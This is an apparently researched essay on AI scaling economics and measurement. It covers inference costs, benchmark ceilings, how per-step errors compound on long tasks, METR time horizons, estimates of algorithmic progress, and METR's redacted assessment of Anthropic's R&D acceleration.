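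In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord points out that Brown and colleagues' coverage curves are also nearly straight between about 20 and 80 per cent. A straight line therefore can't show that o1 does better than repeated attempts, although Ord guesses that o1 does. A steeper line, or one that levels off at a higher score, would be better evidence. Developers should at least plot their old and new models at overlapping compute budgets.

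OpenAI's results for o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people, had no such overlap. o3 scored 76 per cent at the low-compute setting and 88 per cent at the high-compute setting, which used roughly a hundred times the compute. The high-compute setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this test, so its lead over o1 did not come only from better reasoning or more compute.

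Capped scores have to level off eventually. Zheng and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to scores on long agent tasks, and the curves show little gain from additional time on a task beyond a certain point.

A better model can reach the same score with far fewer tokens. In February 2026 Epoch AI compared two models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini, set to high reasoning effort, needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent. Eight months later GPT-5.2, set to low effort, needed about 5 million to match it. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to a fivefold fall over a full year.

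### The price of a fixed score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured this trend across many models. They calculated the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest available price per token, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how quickly the cost of a given score fell, counting only models that no earlier model beat on both price and score.

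| Test | Annual fall in price at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A value below one would mean that prices had risen, so the software data are too limited to establish that prices fell. The rate of decline also depended on the score. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

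Part of the decline came from cheaper chips and more competition. To isolate the effect of better methods, the team looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since sellers have little room to mark these up, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both trends can occur together. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

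One estimate is that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending on inference. Holding cost constant cut the yearly improvement among the price-competitive models studied from 1.30 to 0.68 (in log-odds, a scale that allows for the cap at 100 per cent). The effect was smaller for maths and software. Adjusting for cost made no difference among the seven models that set GPQA records. Seven models are too few to prove much, but this result is a reason to treat "half" as a rough figure.

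### Paying at every use

Ord thinks that gains from using more compute per answer change the economics of AI. A company pays for a training run once, and each additional customer helps cover the cost. If a better answer takes 30 times as many tokens, the company pays for those tokens every time anyone asks.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared two Anthropic models, one from before training in long reasoning and one from after, to find out how much recent progress came from longer reasoning. The later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could reason for different lengths, so he drew a line through its scores to estimate how it would score with only as many tokens as its predecessor used. He attributed any improvement at that length to training and the rest to longer reasoning.

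| Test | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

This is one pair of models from early in the era of reasoning models, and Ord had to assume that the newer one was built on the older. The split also depends on the order of the steps. The older model had not learned to use such long chains of reasoning, so the extra tokens alone would probably have helped it little, and adding them before the training would give training most of the credit. The table supports Ord's economic point, because users get most of the gain only if someone pays for the longer reasoning, but it doesn't show that training was unimportant.

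### Do agents get more expensive as tasks get longer?

An agent that works for hours may use far more tokens than one that answers a question. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) uses a chart from METR to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. Ord divided the agent's cost for a task by the time a skilled person would need, so an agent that costs $20 to do a task that takes a person two hours costs $10 an hour. METR's human software engineers cost about $120 an hour.

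On tasks of the length that suited them best, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour. They became much more expensive near the limit of their abilities:

- xAI's Grok 4 rose from $0.40 to $13 an hour.
- GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks.
- OpenAI's o3 rose from $40 to $350 an hour at its full time horizon of 1.5 hours, where it failed half the time.

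Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that headline progress on long tasks is faster than progress at an affordable cost. He warns that METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, so those models could actually cost several times less.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a rise in cost per task isn't always a sign of diminishing returns. A person also charges about twice as much for a job that takes twice as long. If a new model completes jobs twice as long for twice the money, its cost as a fraction of the human cost hasn't changed, and the same kind of progress can continue without making AI too expensive to compete with people. That becomes a risk only when the fraction rises. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 left the fraction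 roughly unchanged, but it illustrates this with invented curves.

Ord's hourly figures already account for task length, so they measure roughly what Redwood asks for. At $40 an hour, o3 costs a third as much as a person, and at $350 it costs almost three times as much. The two sides disagree about whether this ratio of model cost to human cost is rising from one generation of models to the next, and there are too few curves, with prices too uncertain, to settle the question.

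METR has since tried a more direct comparison, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes. The comparison uses a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that each 1 per cent of speed-up took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. Spending on compute for an agent would be good value if the agent achieved the same speed-up for less. METR stresses that the human figure is very uncertain, and agents had so far contributed little to the contest.

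### How long the burden lasts

In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that inference can be expensive at first but doubts that it stays expensive. Ord's comparison of agents covers models that were the best available when they came out, so it leaves out how cheaply later models can do the same work. If a task costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it, and costs fall tenfold a year, it will cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At Epoch's lower estimate of fivefold a year, it would cost $2,000 after two years.

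One reason for the fall is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's successful attempts. The developer runs the long search once, and users then get similar answers from a model that costs less to use. Developers can also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

Distillation raises the one-time cost of training to lower the cost of each use, so it is worthwhile only if enough people use the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and the developer expects to spend $2 billion running it. If ten times the training compute is enough, the training cost rises to $1 billion, the inference cost falls to $200 million, and the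 total drops from $2.1 billion to $1.2 billion. If it takes a hundred times, training alone costs $10 billion, which is more than the original total.

Epoch mentions some limits of its argument. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do especially well on benchmarks, so measured prices may fall faster than the price of useful work. Models below some size may also be poor general agents, however well developers train them.

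Ord and Epoch are partly describing different customers. A business that can wait a year or two for a given ability will pay much less for it, while one that always needs the best model may pay more over time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a chip shortage would widen this gap by raising the price of frontier models, particularly for agents that process very long texts. Everyday users would move to smaller models, but they might not lose much, since Epoch expects smaller models to match today's frontier models soon.

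## How do small gains in prediction become large gains in ability?

In OpenAI's published figures, the GPT-4 base model typically gave the correct token of code a probability of 40 per cent, and the 2026 base model raised that to only 47 per cent. Yet OpenAI credits the 2026 model with groundbreaking results in mathematics. A small change in loss can accompany a large change in ability because the loss is an average over every token, and a few tokens matter far more than the rest.

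Suppose that one token in a hundred, such as the one that names the theorem to apply, decides whether an argument works. If a new model raises the probability of the right choice on those tokens from 0.1 to 0.5 and changes nothing else, its average loss per token falls by 0.01 × ln 5, or about 0.016. Its chance of completing a proof that needs five right choices in a row rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 32. Another model could lower its loss by the same amount without getting better at proofs, perhaps by learning a company's naming habits and so raising the probability of half of all tokens from 0.90 to 0.93.

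### Tests that run out of room

Test scores can also understate progress, by levelling off while ability keeps growing. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 and GPT-4.1, in 2025, scored 90.2. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

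Each percentage point of accuracy is also a larger improvement when accuracy is already high. A model that goes from 90 to 95 per cent has halved its errors, and its odds of a right answer have risen from 9:1 to 19:1. The same proportional rise in the odds would take a model from 50 to 68 per cent.

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, from December 2025, infers a general limit from a test whose scores have a ceiling. It estimates that ten times the compute adds one or two points on MMLU-Pro, using an S-shaped curve that levels off near 95 per cent and is anchored to two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. The essay takes the curve's exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann's team, but in their law that exponent describes how loss falls with model size, and the exponent for compute is 0.154. Even on the essay's curve, a tenfold increase adds about 12 points starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, where it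 places Claude 4.1, about 3 points from 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. The estimate of one or two points therefore applies to training runs more than ten times larger than either model's.

The essay concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to general intelligence, and that the next generation of models will be only marginally better. Later results count against the second claim. Lee reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU, rose from 13.4 per cent in early 2025 to 44.7 per cent by April 2026. By METR's measure, the length of software task that the best models could complete rose from about six hours to about a working week in the year after the essay. Better methods and longer reasoning contributed to these gains, so the claim about scale alone could still be right, but a flattening MMLU-Pro curve is weak evidence for it.

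### What a pretraining budget makes attainable

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated what scores a developer can reach with a fixed budget. They used about 7,000 model versions released between 2022 and 2026, most of them free to download. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2 per cent of post-trained models exceed. This limit rises along an S-shaped curve when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute usually estimated for GPT-4.

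| Test | Attainable score | Did the limit hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Mostly |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 53.9% | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Yes |

For the last column, the team fitted each curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four tests, the share of newer models under the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent.

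In maths, better post-training kept improving the performance of a given base model. By the end of the data, the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94 per cent on MATH level 5, up from 3 per cent at the start, but only 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Base models already score close to the limit for their size on MMLU-Pro, so post-training adds little and larger base models keep a clear advantage. The "wall" essay thus used a test on which scale still matters more than on most.

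Zhang's team also reduced the six scores to three underlying factors, and only one of them clearly rose with pretraining compute. These results are observational, drawn from models that developers released. If the developers with the most compute also had the best data and methods, the curves reflect the effects of data and methods as well as compute.

### How errors compound

Small gains in accuracy matter most on long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start with a task of n steps in which one mistake ruins the result. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 0.5 gives the length of task that the model finishes half the time:

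n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one point to a single-step test score but makes the longest task a model can finish ten times longer. For that length to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, accuracy has to rise from 50 per cent to 71, 84, 92 and 96. A short test would show gains of 21, 13, 8 and 4 points, and this apparent slowdown is the illusion in the paper's title. Sinha and colleagues argue that if the economic value of an AI system depends on the length of the tasks it can finish, further spending on compute might be worthwhile even when gains on short tests are shrinking.

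However, compounding doesn't remove diminishing returns to compute. When the error rate per step, e, is small, the formula gives a task length of about 0.69/e, so doubling the length requires halving the error rate. If the error rate falls as slowly as the reducible loss in Chinchilla's published law, halving it takes 91 times the compute. Ten times the compute would increase task length by only 43 per cent, and fivefold annual growth in compute would increase it by 28 per cent a year.

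### A long task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues tested how reliably models carry out a long task when they need no outside knowledge or plan of their own. The prompt contained a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

When the models processed one word per turn without writing out their reasoning, all but the smallest Qwen and Gemma models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, though the experiment included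 at most four sizes from any one family, too few to establish a scaling law.

Models that reasoned before answering did far better. The team measured how many words each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not exceed six. By the formula, GPT-5's accuracy per step was about 99.99 per cent and Claude's about 99.95, so a gap of 0.04 percentage points corresponds to a fivefold difference in length. Sinha's team cautions that success on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs.

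### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that mistakes are independent, and that the model never corrects them. None of these assumptions holds in general.

A model's accuracy can fall as its earlier mistakes accumulate. Sinha's team planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns and found that more errors led to lower accuracy at turn 100. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after a clean record, did worse after a faulty one. Pretraining may be the cause, since it teaches a model to continue a text in a way that matches what came before, including the mistakes. Qwen's reasoning models, however, were as accurate after a record full of errors as after a clean one.

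Mistakes also cluster, which can lengthen or shorten the tasks a model can finish. Suppose a model errs on 1 per cent of steps overall, but on 0.1 per cent in half of its tasks and 1.9 per cent in the other half. It finishes tasks of about 115 steps half the time, compared with 69 steps if the errors were spread evenly. But if a model with 99.9 per cent accuracy per step misunderstands 40 per cent of its tasks at the start, and so fails them, the length of task it finishes half the time falls from 693 steps to 182. If it misunderstood more than half of its tasks, no improvement in accuracy per step could raise its success rate to 50 per cent.

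A model that checks its work can complete longer tasks than the formula predicts. If it errs on 1 per cent of steps but finds and repairs nine in ten of those mistakes, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave a lasting error, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Repairing those mistakes has the same effect as making a tenth as many, provided they can be undone.

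### METR's time horizon

METR measures task length in hours of human work instead of steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR times skilled people on tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon is a measure of task difficulty, not of how long the model can run.

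Lee gives all but the last of these values. Faisal (2026) reports the last one second-hand from The Information, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a working week |

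Faisal puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had found the same rate and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute, but it had not slowed by November 2026. Tenfold growth is far faster than the 28 per cent a year that compounding would give if errors fell only as fast as the reducible loss. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better recovery from mistakes probably explain much of the difference.

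The measure becomes unreliable when a model solves most of the hardest tasks, because nothing then sets an upper limit on the estimate. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, calculates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million.

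Another objection is that the tasks are tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that a program can grade every task, none involves working with other agents, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. He also considers METR's sample of human testers small and biased. METR has acknowledged many of the ways its tasks differ from real work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The working-week figure is therefore better evidence about programming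 than about work that depends on judgement.

Results from inside the companies are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. The length of research task they could complete half the time was therefore a few hours at most. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He adds that between June and October the length of task OpenAI's agents completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than those extrapolations predict.

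Naam is right that the level is far lower, but the case for slow growth is less clear. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they succeeded more often than that on tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could handle at a 23 per cent success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, so it can keep measuring progress after models reach the maximum score on any one of them. It assigns each test a difficulty and each model an ability, and assumes that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve as its ability passes the test's difficulty. Once models master the easy tests, the harder ones determine their ranking. Between April and December 2025, OpenAI's best score on the index rose by 8 points, a rate of about 12 points a year.

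A steady gain like this is itself a logarithmic return if compute grows exponentially. With compute growing fivefold a year, 12 points a year means

index = a + 12 · log₅(C) ≈ a + 17 · log₁₀(C)

where C is compute and a is a constant. Each further 12 points takes five times as much added compute as the 12 before. Even this flatters compute, because it gives compute the credit for whatever better methods contributed.

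By contrast, returns to compute appear to increase when measured by the time horizon. If the horizon grows tenfold a year while compute grows fivefold, each extra FLOP adds more to task length than the one before. On a logarithmic scale, however, the horizon rises as steadily as the index, so whether returns diminish depends partly on the choice of scale.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing scale can settle how large a gain in ability is. One more degree on a thermometer always means the same amount of extra heat, but one more point on a benchmark can mean a large gain in ability or almost none. Lewis notes that any success rate above zero at making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative, and that raising it further would matter much less. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but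 perhaps not by how much. This seems right for ability in general, though hours saved or money earned do provide a meaningful unit for a particular job.

The index also depends on which tests it includes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speedup on three measures, all concentrated in programming and maths, where a program can check the answers and developers have focused their reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports a later estimate by METR that Anthropic's progress on the index has roughly doubled in pace since October 2025.

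### Abilities tied to a loss

Pachocki thinks the loss is a better guide than any of these tests, because tests go out of date while the loss has stayed informative. In his essay for OpenAI, he matches models with the abilities that appeared in them.

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | GPT-2 | Writing coherent paragraphs |
| Not given | GPT-3 | Learning a task from a few examples in the prompt |
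| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | Making good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | 2026 models | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and maths |
| 0.76 | Unnamed 2026 model | Groundbreaking results on open maths problems |

OpenAI had been giving its models open maths problems for more than a year before the model with a loss of 0.76 began to resolve them one after another. We would expect ability to rise this suddenly if a proof needs several unlikely choices in a row, as in the example of the five decisive tokens.

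But Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses afterwards. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki concedes in the essay that this was not at all clear in advance. The blog adds that lower loss may not have caused the jump in maths, since almost everything about these models improves over time.

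The loss at which an ability appears also depends on post-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, but only GPT-5.2 had learned to reason at length. The table therefore shows the loss at which OpenAI noticed each ability with the methods it had at the time, and better methods might have produced the ability from an earlier base model. A model that predicts well can also still make false statements, a point that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to researchers at Google DeepMind.

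Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He says he doesn't know what they will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

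## How much of recent progress comes from compute?

By most estimates, more compute and better methods have contributed roughly similar amounts to recent progress. The estimates vary widely, and the two contributions are hard to separate because many of the best methods help only in very large training runs and because developers need compute to find them. METR recently found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

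### A year's progress as a sum

Effective compute is the product of physical compute and the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose a developer trained last year's model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Over the year, the developer's training compute grows fivefold, the industry rate estimated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and its algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. This year's model then takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train but would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ with last year's methods, so effective compute has grown 15-fold.

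Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which makes it possible to speak of shares:

log₁₀ 15 = log₁₀ 5 + log₁₀ 3, or 1.18 = 0.70 + 0.48

Compute accounts for 59 per cent of the growth and better methods for 41 per cent. The same split applies when reducible loss follows a power law. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, the extra compute alone would leave 75 per cent of that loss, and the better methods alone would leave 82 per cent. Together they leave 0.75 × 0.82, or 62 per cent.

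The figure for methods is the weak point, because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, researchers usually estimate how much models should have improved from extra compute alone, and attribute the rest to better methods. Economists estimate productivity in much the same way, as the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Anything missing from the compute figure therefore counts as algorithmic progress, including cleaner training data and practice on problems that resemble the test.

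### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 measurements of how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted standard texts. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold efficiency gain each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The paper also concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better methods had. Its measure covers only pretraining, and its data end before the first reasoning models.

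Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is about sixfold a year, with a wide interval. It uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Scores also reflect post-training, so the estimate includes improvements that Ho's team could not have measured, along with any tuning of models to do well on benchmarks.

In the same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, suggested that the rate might be as high as 60-fold. Scher was measuring how much less compute later models need to catch up to a level that another model has already reached. Developers catching up can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's outputs, which developers trying to reach a new level cannot do.

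With physical compute growing fivefold a year, the three rates would divide progress as follows.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Share from physical compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 59% |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 47% |
| 60-fold | 300-fold | 28% |

The last row shows how much the results depend on the choice of measure, but it describes the frontier poorly because a catch-up rate is weak evidence of how fast the leaders are improving.

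Some evidence suggests a lower rate than any of these. In Patel and Han's experiments with public training recipes, the largest gains from data and from training methods multiply to a total of about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025, or less than twofold a year. But their models were very small, and some methods help large models much more than small ones.

### Methods that pay only at scale

Ho's results implied that efficiency had risen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of that gain. They removed important innovations from small models to measure how much each had helped, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they knew only from other papers contributed a further factor of less than ten.

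Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, and by extrapolating this trend to large models, the team could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, most of it from the change of design.

The scaling laws show how this can happen. Suppose that the reducible loss is K₁ · C^(−κ₁) with an old method and K₂ · C^(−κ₂) with a new one. Setting the two equal gives the compute that the old method needs to match the new one, and dividing by the new method's compute gives the efficiency gain:

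gain = constant × C^(κ₂/κ₁ − 1)

where C is the compute used with the new method. If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is 20 per cent larger, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a method that only breaks even at 10²⁰ FLOP is worth a tenfold saving at 10²⁵. Toby Ord's remark that better methods have lowered the constant in the scaling law without changing how quality scales therefore seems to have at least one large exception.

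Using Chinchilla's scaling law instead of Kaplan's also saves more compute as budgets grow, because the model size Kaplan's law recommends gets further from the best one as compute increases.

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress depend on whose training runs they cover. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, efficiency rose by a factor of tens of thousands for developers who kept scaling at the frontier, while for developers of small models it improved at a rate much closer to that of hardware.

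Scale-dependent methods also undermine the idea of dividing the credit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the usual model as C = A · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. It contrasts this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

If algorithmic quality (A) is 3 and compute (T) is 2, capability is 2 × 2, or 4. Doubling A changes nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 3 increases capability to 9, because the extra compute also allows the previously unused algorithmic quality to take effect. One could credit that increase to the compute or to the algorithms that already existed, and no statistical method can determine which is right.

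The same appendix offers another explanation for what Gundlach's team found. Developers may have invented methods that suit large scale because they knew they would soon have more compute. If they had expected a fixed budget, they might have looked for methods that help at that budget, and perhaps found them. Past data can't show whether this is true, since training compute grew throughout the period.

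### How much the bias matters

Growing compute inflates estimates of efficiency gains by an amount that depends on how efficiency is measured. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* He imagines that mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. An analyst who looks back after years of scaling will credit the design with the fourfold saving, although it would have saved much less if compute had not grown.

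Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each new model with a recent one, which reduces the potential error in measuring efficiency gains. In his example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. With the 2025 methods, it would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at a fixed scale is 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this is about three-quarters of the apparent gain.

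The difference matters for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. Whether progress then speeds up or fizzles out depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. An inflated efficiency figure makes r look too high. Davidson thinks the correction is probably small, but only the companies have the measurements that would confirm this, and he asks them to publish them.

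### The compute behind the methods

Researchers also need compute to discover methods. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released, including GPT-4.5, used less than half of the $5 billion. Most of the rest paid for experiments and for training unreleased models. This is an outside estimate based largely on reported spending, but it agrees with Bengio and colleagues' view that companies use most of their compute for research and development.

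The usual accounting counts only the compute in a model's own training run. If a company spends a billion dollars on experiments and finds a way to halve the cost of training, the whole saving is counted as algorithmic progress, even though much of it came from the compute used in the experiments. Some of the "41 per cent" in the worked example is therefore an indirect return on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that a method whose advantage appears only at large scale is hard to discover without large experiments, so a shortage of compute could slow the discovery of methods as well as their use.

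### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Researchers could answer some of these questions from a company's internal records, and METR has seen Anthropic's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, but Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

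According to METR's summary, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, the information it saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute by area, the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and spending on AI agents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

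Redactions hide METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the most useful figures for separating the contribution of compute from that of methods. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

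METR's main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that, by this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

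The estimate relies partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. With only the released models, a single jump at Claude Mythos, a model from spring 2026, explains the scores about as well as a lasting change in the pace of progress. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting change more likely.

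The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or statistical assumptions. Other reasonable assumptions about how task difficulty is spread gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about as well. Drawing also on the redacted evidence, METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast. The team said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, and not all its members agreed with the central estimate.

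Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

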